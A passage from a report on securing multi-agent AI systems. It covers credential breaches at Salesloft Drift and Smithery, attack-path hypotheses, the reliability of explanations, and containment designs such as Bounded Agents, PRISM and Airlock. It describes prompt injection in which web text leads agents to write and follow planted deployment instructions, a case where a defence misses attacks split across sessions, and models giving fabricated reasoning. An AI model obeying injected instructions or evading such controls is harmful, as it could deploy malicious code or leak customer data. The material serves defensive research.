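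Li and colleagues rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph, a widely used framework for agent workflows, to see if the ranking depended on their own software. The original MESA scores still correlated with attack success, at 0.71 for one model and 0.86 for the other. Since the roles, tasks and layouts were the same, this is evidence that the ranking holds when the framework changes, but not that it would hold for a different business.

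The customer-service results also come from models that were weak by 2026 standards. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three used to test the ranking, gave the right answer in only 40% to 75% of cases without any attack. A stronger model might detect more false messages, or it might pass on a convincing one more effectively. The tests also counted an attack as successful only if it caused a wrong decision on a task with a fixed workflow, so they don't measure harms such as theft of the customer database, which can happen even when the refund decision is correct.

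### One chat agent's credentials and hundreds of companies

In August 2025, an attacker trying to steal data used credentials taken from one supplier, Salesloft, to enter many companies' systems. Salesloft runs Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Drift held OAuth tokens, a common kind of delegated credential, for its customers' other systems. For many customers, these included Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own customers.

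Salesloft's *Trust Center* reports that, according to the security firm Mandiant, the attacker had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded material from its code repositories. The attacker then got into Drift's cloud environment, took customers' tokens, and used them to read the customers' data. The attacker did not need to fool the chat agent's model, because the tokens worked without it.

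*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker exported large amounts of data from "numerous" companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August. The attacker then searched that data for passwords and keys to other systems. Tokens for Drift's email integration also gave access to a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

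Google's threat intelligence group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. In September, The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The number harmed probably lies between the two, because some companies may not have finished investigating or may have chosen not to disclose an impact. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, wrote that the attack had affected hundreds of organisations through "a single integration point", but it investigated only its own systems.

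Reports from three customers show why the same set of stolen tokens led to different results. On 17 August, the attacker used the tokens to copy the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Some customers had pasted credentials into those cases, and Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. Each might have given the attacker access to a customer's account. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

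At the identity company Okta, the attacker had a token but couldn't use it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that Okta's Salesforce system accepted connections only from approved network addresses. In a logical attack graph, this step would have two preconditions, a valid token and an approved address, and the attacker met only the first. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it directly to Salesforce, so the graph would have no arrow from Drift to Sophos's customer records. A count of Drift's customers would include Okta and Sophos along with Cloudflare, so it measures how far the attacker might have got but is a poor measure of harm.

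Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that attackers compromised another shared application, Gainsight, from late October 2025 and used its tokens to enter an undisclosed number of companies' Salesforce systems. Okta also used Gainsight and again escaped harm.

### One token and 3,243 applications

Smithery, a company that lists MCP servers and hosts many of them, had a similar concentration of access in June 2025. GitGuardian, a security firm that looks for leaked credentials, found a flaw in how Smithery built servers from code that outsiders submitted. Someone who submitted a server could make the build process include files from outside their project. One of those files contained a token for Fly.io, the cloud service where Smithery ran its servers.

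The token was meant to give access to stored server images, but it also carried permission to control the running machines. GitGuardian could use it to list 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers and some part of Smithery's own infrastructure. GitGuardian confirmed that it could use the token to run commands on a hosted server, and captured a customer's API key from traffic to one. It concluded that an attacker could have done the same across the platform and collected credentials from thousands of customers.

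That last figure is an estimate of what was possible, and GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. GitGuardian reported it on 13 June, and Smithery replaced the token on 14 June and finished the repair on 15 June.

| Shared component | Within the attacker's reach | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | More than 700 potentially affected organisations | 22 companies with a confirmed impact by September 2025; full number unknown |
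| Smithery | 3,243 applications, mostly MCP servers | None found |

Both cases are good evidence that one component can give access to hundreds or thousands of others, but not of how often that happens, because researchers and journalists write about the shared components that failed or nearly did. The harm also came from a different source than in Li and colleagues' experiments. Drift mattered because of the credentials it held, and a masking test would probably have ranked it low for most of its customers, since a company can keep handling support cases without a chat window on its website.

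Credentials are easier to examine in advance than an agent's reliance on a message, although each party may see only part of the access they give. A Drift customer could list what its own token gave access to, but only Salesloft could see that it was storing tokens for hundreds of companies. At Smithery, a list of the credentials and their intended uses would have missed the problem, because the token had a dangerous permission it didn't need. GitGuardian found the problem by asking Fly.io which applications the token could reach, a check Smithery could have made itself.

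## How a suspected path becomes an explained hypothesis

GitGuardian could settle its suspicion about Smithery's token by asking Fly.io what the token could reach. Most suspected attack paths take more work to check because they have several steps, and each needs its own evidence. Meanwhile, someone has to decide whether to restrict an agent that other people rely on. An *attack hypothesis* is a claimed path, stated with the evidence for each step and an observation that would refute it.

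A hypothesis is different from an alert, a risk score or a finding. An *alert* is a notice that an event, such as research agent B opening a site it had never visited, matched a rule. It doesn't show where the event could lead. A *risk score* is a number for ranking problems. A *finding* is a weakness or path that someone has confirmed. A hypothesis may start from an alert or a high score, and it becomes a finding if someone confirms every step.

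### One hypothesis written out

Suppose an employee of the example company finds a note from B in the shared store S, telling its reader to add an unfamiliar software package to the next release. With invented details, the hypothesis for path 5 might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claimed path | web → B → S → K → T2. Text on a web page led B to write the note, and K will follow it and deploy the package |
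| Step web → B | Confirmed. B's log contains the page, and the note repeats a hidden instruction from it word for word |
| Step B → S | Confirmed. The store's log shows B saving the note on Tuesday |
| Step S → K | Inferred. K has permission to read every note, but no log shows it reading this one |
| Step K → T2 | Confirmed. K deployed a release on Monday with the credential it still holds |
| Assumptions | The logs are complete, and nobody checks K's releases before they go out |
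| Confidence | About one in two |
| What would refute it | The program that passes notes to K turns out to leave out B's notes |
| Proposed containment | Stop K reading B's notes until someone has checked them |
| Cost | Developers pass B's research to K by hand, perhaps an hour's work a day |

The confidence is based on the same illustrative assumption as before, that each influence edge works half the time. The page has already influenced B, so only the step from the notes to K is still uncertain.

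A bare score for the same path would be 10 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2.5, the harm of a bad deployment multiplied by the chance that both influence edges work. The next highest score among the five paths is 1.25, so the company has good reason to look at path 5 first. But nobody could work out from the score which log to open, which permission to withdraw or when to restore it. The score is also out of date, because B has now written the note and the expected harm is 5. The company would know this only if it had kept the evidence for each step.

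The hypothesis also helps the company decide when to stop. If the program does leave out B's notes, K can go on working as before. But B has still followed a stranger's instruction and also reports to planner O, so the company should now examine paths 3 and 4. A test in which K ignored the note would lower confidence in the hypothesis, but it would be weaker evidence because a differently worded note might still work.

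### Derivations with a reason for every edge

An explanation of a path can be *faithful*, meaning that it matches how the estate really works, or merely plausible. The most explicit kind is a logical derivation, in which every edge carries the rule and the facts that produced it. In the notation MulVAL uses, a rule for the step from S to K might be:

```
influenced(Y) :-
    influenced(X),
    canWrite(X, Store),
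    canRead(Y, Store).
```

An attacker influences B, B can write to the notes, and K can read them, so by the rule, the attacker can influence K. An analyst who doubts this can check each fact separately. But if the rule doesn't hold for K, because K never reads what B wrote or ignores it, the derivation is only plausible.

Stevanovic and Wachter automated most of the work of producing such derivations for web applications. Language models helped them write the rules, which have two layers. One covers general techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, and the other links those techniques to things a scanner can detect. At run time, MulVAL derives the paths without the language models and labels each step as either a starting fact or the application of a rule. The median exercise took about 25 seconds.

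Every edge therefore had a justification, but the graphs often missed the intended attack. In 24 of the 54 exercises, no path contained any of the vulnerability types that the exercise required. One exercise needed two advanced attacks on the way web servers handle requests, but its graph included a path to the goal that used neither. MulVAL may have found another way in or derived one that doesn't work. The evaluation compared paths only with the intended solution, so it can't show which happened. The researchers inspected the rules by hand and couldn't say how much of the error came from the scanners, the translation into facts or the rules.

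Derivations can also be used to check a model's suggestions. Stevanovic and Wachter describe EntailLLM, a system that treats attack paths proposed by a language model as hypotheses. It lets an agent try a path only if that path follows logically from a store of expert knowledge.

*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to AI agents themselves. Its software reads an agent's source code and builds a graph of what the agent's tools can access and where the data can go. Conventional program analysis establishes as much as it can, and a language model fills in what depends on meaning, such as whether a condition in the code is a permission check. The model can't overrule what the program analysis has established, and it can raise but never lower the sensitivity label on a piece of data. If the software can't interpret a piece of code, it marks that code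 as unknown instead of safe.

The paper's worked example resembles path 5. One tool fetches news and keeps its access token in a shared store, and another sends the contents of that store to a preferences service. The token therefore reaches a service that doesn't need it, although each tool looks harmless by itself. Each edge in this path corresponds to specific lines of code, so a developer can check it without trusting the model.

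To test the method, Santra and colleagues planted chains of this kind in agents and measured how well the software reconstructed them. It scored 0.980 out of 1, compared with 0.903 for the best method that used only a language model and at most 0.342 for program analysis alone. Combining the two approaches helped, at least with planted chains in Python code that the analyst can read in full.

They then examined 43 unmodified agents, and the results show why a hypothesis should state how each step was confirmed. The researchers confirmed by hand that 123 paths to code execution or exposed credentials existed in the code. A separate AI agent confirmed about 1,800 further paths of medium to high impact. The researchers also wrote working exploits for ten of the most serious findings. All three groups could be called confirmed, but only the exploits show that an attack succeeds, because a path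 in the code may still depend on a language model calling the right tools in the right order.

### Counterfactuals and written narratives

A *counterfactual* explanation describes what would change if one thing were different. For path 5, it might be "if K could not read B's notes, this path would be gone". Anyone with the graph can check this by deleting the connection and running the search again. The claim is faithful if the graph is right, but readers could easily take it to mean that production deployment would become unreachable, when it could still be reached through the planner. A useful counterfactual therefore has to name the target as well as the path.

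Some counterfactuals describe the software that raised the alarm rather than the system under attack. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) gives the example of an alert that would have lower priority if the sender's address were not on a list of known threats. This counterfactual can accurately explain the alert's priority even if the address is on the list by mistake. An analyst who wants to know whether an attack is possible needs a counterfactual about the system that might be attacked.

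The third kind of explanation is a prose narrative written by a language model. It is the easiest kind to read but the hardest to check, because the text doesn't distinguish what the model found from what it assumed. For example, a narrative for path 5 might include the claim that K "reads the notes before each release", which sounds like an observation but may be a guess based on K's permissions.

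Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, examined how often such narratives go wrong when the conclusion is right. Four language models looked for a memory error in 64 pairs of functions, each pair containing a vulnerable version and a repaired one, and two security experts read the models' explanations. Hu and colleagues reported that about 60% of correct "vulnerable" verdicts came with fabricated or uncheckable claims. Depending on the model, 19% to 34% of explanations relied on claims about code or conventions the model had not seen. One model, Sonnet-5, cited outside knowledge such as earlier bug reports in 44% of its explanations, and 61% of those claims were wrong.

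In one example, a program frees a piece of memory and then reads from it. The model correctly identifies this type of error but points to the wrong lines, because an outdated comment misled it about what an earlier function does. The same comment also misled a second model acting as a judge. An engineer who trusted the explanation would change the wrong lines and leave the error in place. A narrative about an attack path could do similar damage if it named the right target but the wrong route, because the company would then withdraw the wrong permission.

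Hu and colleagues responded by requiring the model to fill in a structured record of each memory operation, the change it causes and any assumption about code the model can't see. Software then checks the entries against the source code, using a language model only where a check depends on meaning. They report that this method caught 87% of the reasoning errors that a model missed when judging free prose. They tested it on memory errors in ordinary software, but the table for path 5 follows the same principle. The inferred step from S to K has its own row, where readers are less likely to miss it than in the middle of a sentence.

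### AgentSOC and the choice of a response

Roy and Singh (2026), in *AgentSOC*, connected hypotheses to recommendations in a prototype for a *security operations centre*, the team that monitors an organisation's alerts. The software first combines an alert with what the organisation knows about the user and the machines. GPT-4 then proposes several explanations, each with a confidence. A graph check rejects those that don't fit the network and its permissions. Finally, a formula ranks the possible responses:

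score = 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact

The organisation can change the weights to suit its risk tolerance. The design sends responses with a high business impact to an analyst and lets the software carry out others automatically, although the prototype only simulated them.

In the worked incident, a finance employee's account requests access to a finance database server that it has never used before. GPT-4 proposed three explanations:

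| Explanation | Confidence | Graph check |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is misusing the account to move between machines | 0.74 | Possible |
| Someone is abusing a login ticket to gain privileges | 0.52 | Possible if certain credentials are on the server |
| A harmless configuration mistake | 0.21 | Rejected |

The confidences add up to 1.47, so they are not the probabilities of three competing explanations. A bigger problem is that the check rejected only the harmless explanation, on the grounds that the graph contained no service or scheduled task linked to the account. There may have been none, or the graph may have been missing one. Roy and Singh present the rejection as evidence that the check removes false leads, but its main purpose is to reject impossible attacks, and this incident doesn't show it doing that.

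The formula then ranked isolating the employee's workstation first (0.599), followed by disabling the account (0.498) and continuing to monitor (0.105). Isolation had a higher estimated containment value than disabling the account (0.92 against 0.84) and a lower estimated business impact (0.15 against 0.30), so these estimates put it ahead for any choice of positive weights. Roy and Singh acknowledge that they used simplified rules for business impact instead of live data.

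The formula also leaves out the confidence in the hypothesis. Isolating the workstation would score 0.599 even if the evidence for an attack were very weak. One remedy is to multiply the containment value by the confidence. In this incident, isolation would still rank first unless the confidence fell below about 8%. With a more disruptive response, the omission could matter a good deal.

Roy and Singh ran small tests, using 5,000 events from a set of login records collected at Los Alamos National Laboratory and an invented network of 50 nodes. The whole process took about 506 milliseconds, including 480 for GPT-4 and 8 for the graph check. These times suggest that checking hypotheses against a graph adds little delay, at least on a network of that size. Roy and Singh also claim that the process makes decisions more consistent and reduces analysts' work, but they measured neither effect.

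*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes monitoring software that reports attack paths through groups of AI agents. The software records which agents and tools interact and compares the sequence with a library of risky paths. If it finds a match, it checks the steps again with a stricter setting. Its report gives the entry point, the route, the weakness at each component and a suggested repair. If no single step looks abnormal, the software passes the case to a person.

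He and colleagues tested it on an email assistant and on Microsoft's general-purpose system Magentic-One, using attacks they wrote themselves. In the email assistant, one reason given for detecting an attack was that the classifying agent had passed a message straight to the replying agent. But the paper also lists that hand-over as part of a normal workflow, so the reason is plausible but isn't evidence of an attack. The message's content and the unauthorised recipient address were better grounds for suspicion.

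### Whether explanations improve analysts' decisions

Even a faithful explanation may not improve a decision, since a person can accept it without checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than fabricated output.

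In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product on the company's behalf with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst classified 25 real emails as malicious or not. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdicts and could read its explanations, while a control group of 52 had no AI help. The remaining 59 received the emails in the agent's order without knowing it. In each set of emails, the researchers had reversed two of the agent's verdicts, so that it appeared to have cleared a malicious email and flagged a harmless one, and had added explanations that fitted the emails.

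Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. For harmless emails the agent had wrongly flagged, the error rates were 54% with the verdict and 48% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The analysts therefore relied too much on the agent when it said an email was safe. This was partly reasonable, because the researchers had told them that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, compared with 80% of "malicious" ones. But in security work, missing an attack does more harm than pursuing a false alarm. An analyst reviewing an agent system faces the same difficulty when a tool reports no attack path to production deployment, since the report may offer nothing to check.

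Analysts who reviewed the emails the agent had cleared caught 54% of the wrongly cleared ones. Nobody would catch these under Bono's proposal, which is that analysts skip cleared emails because they mostly agree with the agent. The proposal would, however, let analysts find an estimated 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming the agent made no mistakes. About 83% of that gain came from the shorter queue, and the rest from the agent's verdicts and explanations together. The trial can't separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the explanations. The verdict appeared on the main screen, but the explanation was in a separate file that some analysts may never have opened.

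*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) did separate them in an experiment, although with lay participants. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates judged whether a model had correctly answered difficult science and mathematics problems. Each person saw four correct and four incorrect answers.

| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
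|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. Palod and colleagues favour giving both sides and claim that only this led people to accept more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than they did with no explanation. But their own figures show the same effect, to a smaller degree, for the summary. The full reasoning text also produced the same overall accuracy as the two-sided version, 60.4%. The best evidence for giving both sides is that people accepted wrong answers seven points less often than the group shown no explanation, but each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the gap could easily be chance.

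Rajhans compared four styles of explanation for security alerts, with 12 analysts and 12 graduate students. Every participant judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. Accuracy was 65% with a confidence display, 71% with a short written reason, 78% with a counterfactual and 82% with a confidence display that people could expand to see the reason. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the last two. Participants took 21.2 seconds per alert with counterfactuals and 16.7 with written reasons, and they rated counterfactuals as the most demanding style. Novices tended to trust the written reasons too readily. Every alert came with an explanation, so the study can't show whether any style was better than none.

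None of these three experiments involved attack paths through an organization's AI agents. Unlike classifying an email or an alert, judging path 5 requires an analyst to follow several steps and consider the disruption from restricting a working agent. There is little evidence even for ordinary security work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how different ways of showing confidence affect analysts' decisions to escalate an alert. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* proposes a trial in which junior and senior analysts work under time pressure, with and without a language model, while researchers vary the reasoning, sources and confidence the model provides.

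Until then, research on other kinds of work offers some guidance. According to the review in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance, but *ContextBuddy* (2025) warns that experienced analysts may then give good advice too little weight. Its user study gave analysts evidence for and against each type of intrusion, without a recommendation.

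A security operations centre described in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) divided the work in a similar way. Its AI assistant gathered evidence from several systems and drafted the report, while the analyst made the decision. For path 5, an assistant could collect the logs and present the four steps before showing its confidence or proposed containment. The analyst would then check the one inferred step by finding out whether K ever receives B's notes.

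## What to cut: containment before and during an attack

If research agent B's notes reach coding agent K, the company has to decide what to switch off, possibly before anyone has finished checking. *Containment* means limiting what a compromised component can still reach. The best choice depends on which paths each option blocks, how much ordinary work it stops, and how far the attacker's text has already spread.

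### Pausing, isolating, revoking and rolling back

*Pausing* K stops it from taking further actions but leaves its context and credentials unchanged. If K has already read the bad note, the note will still be in its context when it resumes. A pause also doesn't stop an attacker from using a copied credential. In the Salesloft case, pausing the Drift chat agent would not have helped, because the attacker used the agent's tokens without going through the agent.

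*Isolating* K cuts its connections to everything else while it keeps running. Responders might do this to see what K tries next. It disrupts the company's work about as much as a pause, because K can't do anything useful in the meantime.

*Revoking one permission* removes a single arrow from the graph. Without its deployment permission, K can still write and test code, and a developer can release that code. If the deployment service itself rejects the old credential, revocation also stops anyone who has copied it from deploying code with it.

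*Rolling back* restores an earlier state, such as Monday's copy of the notes store S, from before B wrote the bad note. This repairs damage but leaves the attack path open, because the page is still on the web and B could write the same note again. A rollback also cannot retrieve customer records that have left the company.

Telling an agent to stop does not always work. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the controls in seven agent frameworks and protocols. Under MCP, the program that receives a cancellation request may ignore it. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message carry on with it. None of the seven has a control for finding which agents have already used a bad output. Blocking an action at the service that accepts it is therefore more reliable than asking the agent to stop.

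Rollback has its own drawbacks. LangGraph can return a workflow to a saved point and rerun everything after it. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, this prevented the bad actions, but only 16% of the healthy work at risk survived without being redone. The reruns also repeated 25 actions on outside systems. If one of those actions were a refund, the customer might get the money twice.

### Disruption costs on the example estate

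Suppose that disabling a component for a day costs the company the following amounts of lost work, in invented relative units: mail agent A 2, research agent B 3, planner O 10, notes store S 1, coding agent K 4 and refund agent F 5. The five smallest component cuts then cost:

| What the company disables | Disruption cost |
|---|---|
| A and B | 5 |
| F and K | 9 |
| O and S | 11 |
| O and B | 13 |
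| O and K | 14 |

The cheapest is {A, B}, but it stops the company's agents from reading any email or web pages.

Revoking permissions is less disruptive. Suppose withdrawing K's permission to deploy has a disruption score of 1, because a developer can release the software by hand, and withdrawing F's permission to export customer records has a score of 2. Withdrawing both has a total score of 3, protects both targets and leaves every agent running. F can still look up the one record it needs for a refund. This protects the customer records only if the harm comes from exporting them. If reading single records could also do serious damage, the company would have to restrict F further.

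A graph with one node per agent can't show this option, because it only allows for keeping or removing an agent. A ranking formula such as AgentSOC's wouldn't show it either, unless someone had already added the narrower response to the list of responses to rank.

Withdrawing the two permissions also has an advantage once an attack has begun. Disabling A and B keeps new text out but doesn't stop a bad note already in the store. If B has also passed the same text to the planner, the minimum-weight component cut is now {F, K}, with a weight of 9. The two-permission cut still has a weight of 3, and it works even if K has read the note. If the company knows that the note is the only contaminated item and that nothing has read it, the company can withhold just that note instead.

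### Authority that can only narrow

The company can also limit the damage before an attack. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes a system in which an agent that delegates work can pass on some or all of its authority, but never more. A gateway outside the language model calculates the new limits and checks every action against them, so injected text can't widen them.

An agent's *scope* has four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it may not take (X). When the planner delegates to K, the gateway combines the planner's scope with the scope for K's role:

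(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

K gets only the resources, actions and data that appear in both scopes, and it has to obey the prohibitions from both. The chain also has a budget for impact. Each resource has a fixed impact between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a resource only if that impact fits within what remains:

reachable resources = resources in scope with impact ≤ budget ceiling − budget already used

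Suppose production deployment has an impact of 0.8 and the session starts with a budget of 1. If earlier actions have used 0.3, only 0.7 is left and K can't deploy, even though deployment is within its scope. A hijacked session would reach this limit, but so would a long, legitimate one.

Muruaga's blast-radius theorem is that the set of reachable resources never grows from one agent in the chain to the next. The scope can only shrink, the ceiling can only fall, and each agent inherits the budget already used by the one before it, so any resource that passes both tests for the later agent also passed them for the earlier one. The result depends on the gateway tracking the budget correctly and giving each resource the same impact throughout the chain. The theorem also holds if the set stays the same size, so delegation adds no safety when K's role permits everything the planner may do.

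The theorem covers authority but not influence. Mail agent A has little authority of its own, but an attacker who controls it may still use its summaries to lead the planner to have K deploy something.

The bans on combinations block some attacks of this kind, because the gateway records which types of action have already happened in the session. In a test with 544 data-stealing cases, the gateway blocked all of them. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9% of the attacks succeeded, so the protection depends heavily on someone listing the right pairs. In another 510 cases, a single action did the harm, and 60.4% of these attacks succeeded even with the full list because the agent was allowed to take that action. A bad deployment by K could be such a case, although the design can also require a person's approval for high-impact actions.

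Path 5 can get past the gateway because the gateway starts a new history with each session. If B writes its note in one session and K reads it in another, neither history contains both steps, so the gateway can't detect the combination. Muruaga tested an attack split across two sessions, and the gateway let it through, as expected from its design.

Muruaga tested the defence against a model that offers no resistance by inserting the attacker's tool call into the run after the agent's first legitimate call. Across four simulated workplaces, the defence cut data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero, destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. In a separate set of runs, it also reduced the share of user tasks that agents completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve actions and by 13.9 points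 when nobody could. The results against the inserted calls are good, but those calls didn't adapt to the defence, and Muruaga created all 23 of the attacks that did target its rules.

A permission can also be narrower than an action type. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ties an approval to the exact details of one request, with an expiry time and a limited number of uses. If a release manager approved one version of K's software and K then substituted another, K would need a new approval. A note claiming that the manager had approved the change would have no effect, because only the host program can issue approvals.

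AGATE separately checks where the data in a request came from, to catch an agent that copies a secret into an ordinary-looking message. This check blocked at least one request in six of eleven harmless file-processing scenarios. It also missed some transfers, because rewriting a request's parameters could get data past it.

### Taking away tools that a task does not need

Some permissions cost nothing to withdraw, because the agent can do the job without them. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, look for these by experiment. They run a task in a *sandbox*, a test environment that they can reset, then take a tool away and see if the agent still succeeds:

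necessity = chance of success with the tool − chance of success without it

One of their cases is an operations assistant with 47 tools, 21 of them high-risk. Its task is to find out from the logs why a software release failed and file a bug report. With all its tools, it succeeded 93% of the time. Without the tool for reading cloud files, it succeeded 5% of the time, and without the tool for creating a report, 8%. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the assistant had used it in 31% of its runs to search the logs. Without it, the assistant read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. An administrator who chose which tools to remove based on usage records would have kept the command line, one of the most dangerous tools an agent can have.

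Testing every combination of 47 tools is impossible, so PRISM trains a model on a sample of 512 runs per benchmark and uses it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 88.7% of the time when one or two tools were missing, and 81.4% when only 20% to 40% of the tools remained. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles and chooses a set of tools for each role. When a new task arrives, PRISM picks the role from the task description alone, before the agent has read any outside data. If two roles seem plausible, it grants only the tools they share and asks the user about the others.

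When choosing tools, PRISM also considers which of them an attacker could use one after another. Luo and colleagues define blast radius as the share of all high-risk tools that an attacker could reach from the worst starting tool. This measure counts every high-risk tool equally, whereas the example estate gives each target its own weight. When PRISM ignored which tools could be used in sequence, the agents completed almost as many tasks, but the blast radius rose from 15.9% to 27.3%.

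| Measure | All tools | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Tools per role | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Blast radius | 100% | 15.9% |
| Injection cases with a high-risk action | 58.2% | 6.1% |

The average role lost 78.3% of its tools, and the small fall in completed tasks could be due to chance. The last row comes from 486 injection cases in one of the three benchmarks. Most of the remaining failures involved tasks that needed permission to change something.

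A sandbox is more predictable than a working company, so a tool that seems unnecessary in the sandbox may be needed when something goes wrong at a company. In 200 checks, the map of reachable tools included an average of 0.7 tools that an attacker couldn't reach, and it missed seven connections in which the agent passed on a credential in ordinary prose. Luo and colleagues tested only single agents, so the results don't cover permissions that become dangerous when several agents share them.

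For path 5, the method still suggests testing whether K does its job just as well without B's notes. If it does, the company can permanently remove K's access to them without losing anything. It can't do the same with K's permission to deploy, because K's job requires deployment on some days.

### Tracing a fault forward and cutting ahead of it

Zhan and colleagues built Airlock for attacks and faults that get past such limits. Each machine runs a supervising program, and agents must go through it to exchange messages, use shared data or act on the outside world. The system keeps a provenance graph of what each agent has read and used, and a *delegation tree* of which agent gave work to which. Permissions can only narrow as work passes down the tree, as in Muruaga's design.

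If Airlock ran the example estate and an alert identified B's note as bad, it would respond as follows:

1. It traces forward from the note to every agent that used it, to whatever those agents then produced, and to the agents that used that. The timing matters. If K last read the notes on Monday and B wrote the bad one on Tuesday, K is clean.
2. Under *full quarantine*, the default, it pauses every contaminated agent, blocks its outputs and holds its files and pending actions.
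3. Under the more selective option, it draws a new graph of the work now in progress and the next step open to each agent. It then looks for the cheapest set of switches that separates the contaminated work from the actions the company wants to protect.

The switches include holding a task, a message or an agent's output, and revoking a single permission. Finding the least disruptive set is a minimum-cut problem and is hard in general, but a single flow calculation usually solves it because most of these switches affect one agent and nest inside one another.

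A switch is useless if it takes effect after the harm. Airlock therefore counts a switch as blocking an action only if

current time + planning allowance + delay in reaching the machine < earliest time of the action

The allowance is 0.05 seconds and the default delay is 0.4 seconds. The calculation would count revoking K's permission if K were due to deploy in ten seconds, but not if K were due to deploy in 0.3 seconds. In that case, it would have to search for a faster switch.

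New messages keep arriving while the calculation runs, so Airlock first blocks more than it expects to need. It waits until each machine has confirmed the blocks and sent its log up to that point, then lifts the unnecessary ones. Zhan and colleagues prove that no contaminated action can reach a protected target after this confirmation. The proof doesn't cover actions between the alert and the confirmation, a gap with a median of 0.18 seconds in the main tests.

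### A bad schedule in a smart home

The smart-home test has three agents. A planner writes a schedule for the devices once at the start. An assistant reads the schedule, answers users' questions and sometimes switches a desk lamp. An automation agent controls two other devices and never reads the schedule. Zhan and colleagues put a false entry in the schedule and raised an alert either before the assistant read the schedule or 15 seconds after the assistant started work.

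By the time of the late alert, the assistant had typically sent seven wrong lamp commands. Another 13 were still to come, starting 7.6 seconds later. Almost none of these were pending yet, so clearing a queue would not have stopped them. The table shows what happened after the late alert, averaged over five runs.

| Response | Wrong lamp commands | Contaminated answers | Automation commands |
|---|---|---|---|
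| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the planner's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Selective cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the schedule did not help, because the assistant had already read it and had the false entry in its memory. Stopping the team protected the lamp by shutting down the assistant. Blocking every device command also stopped the automation agent, which was not at fault. The selective cut revoked only the assistant's permission to use the lamp, so the assistant and the automation agent both kept running.

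But none of the assistant's answers after the late alert was correct, whichever containment response was used. The selective cut kept the assistant running, and it gave users about 33 contaminated answers. Zhan and colleagues had set up the test to protect device commands but not answers, so the cut worked as configured. If wrong answers could harm someone, full quarantine would be better until a rollback had cleared the assistant's memory.

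With the early alert, the simplest response, blocking the schedule before the assistant read it, worked best. It prevented every wrong command and kept all 45 answers correct. Both of Airlock's options also prevented the wrong commands, but they blocked the schedule in time in only one run out of five and averaged 9 correct answers. In a simulation where wrong answers had no value, the selective cut blocked the schedule every time. How much an operator values continued service can therefore determine where the cut is made.

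A second smart-home test gives better evidence for the selective cut. Language-model agents used a shared calendar to prepare three meeting rooms and a lobby. One booking was false, and the agent that read it accepted it in every run. After the alert, both of Airlock's options stopped all the wrong lamp commands and announcements across six model set-ups. When the false booking entered through the main planner, full quarantine left all six of a user's questions unanswered. The selective cut let the assistant answer five correctly, because only one concerned the affected room.

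### How much healthy work survived

The largest comparison used seven workflows, each with seven agents on three machines. Simple scripts stood in for the agents so every response faced the same fault. A run counted as clean if no contaminated action reached a protected target after the alert.

| Response | Clean runs (of 54) | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the source's output | 3 | 100% |
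| Stop the source's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream | 54 | 38% |
| Block all protected actions | 54 | 65% |
| Trace, then hold contaminated outputs and actions | 54 | 94% |
| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Selective cut | 54 | 100% |

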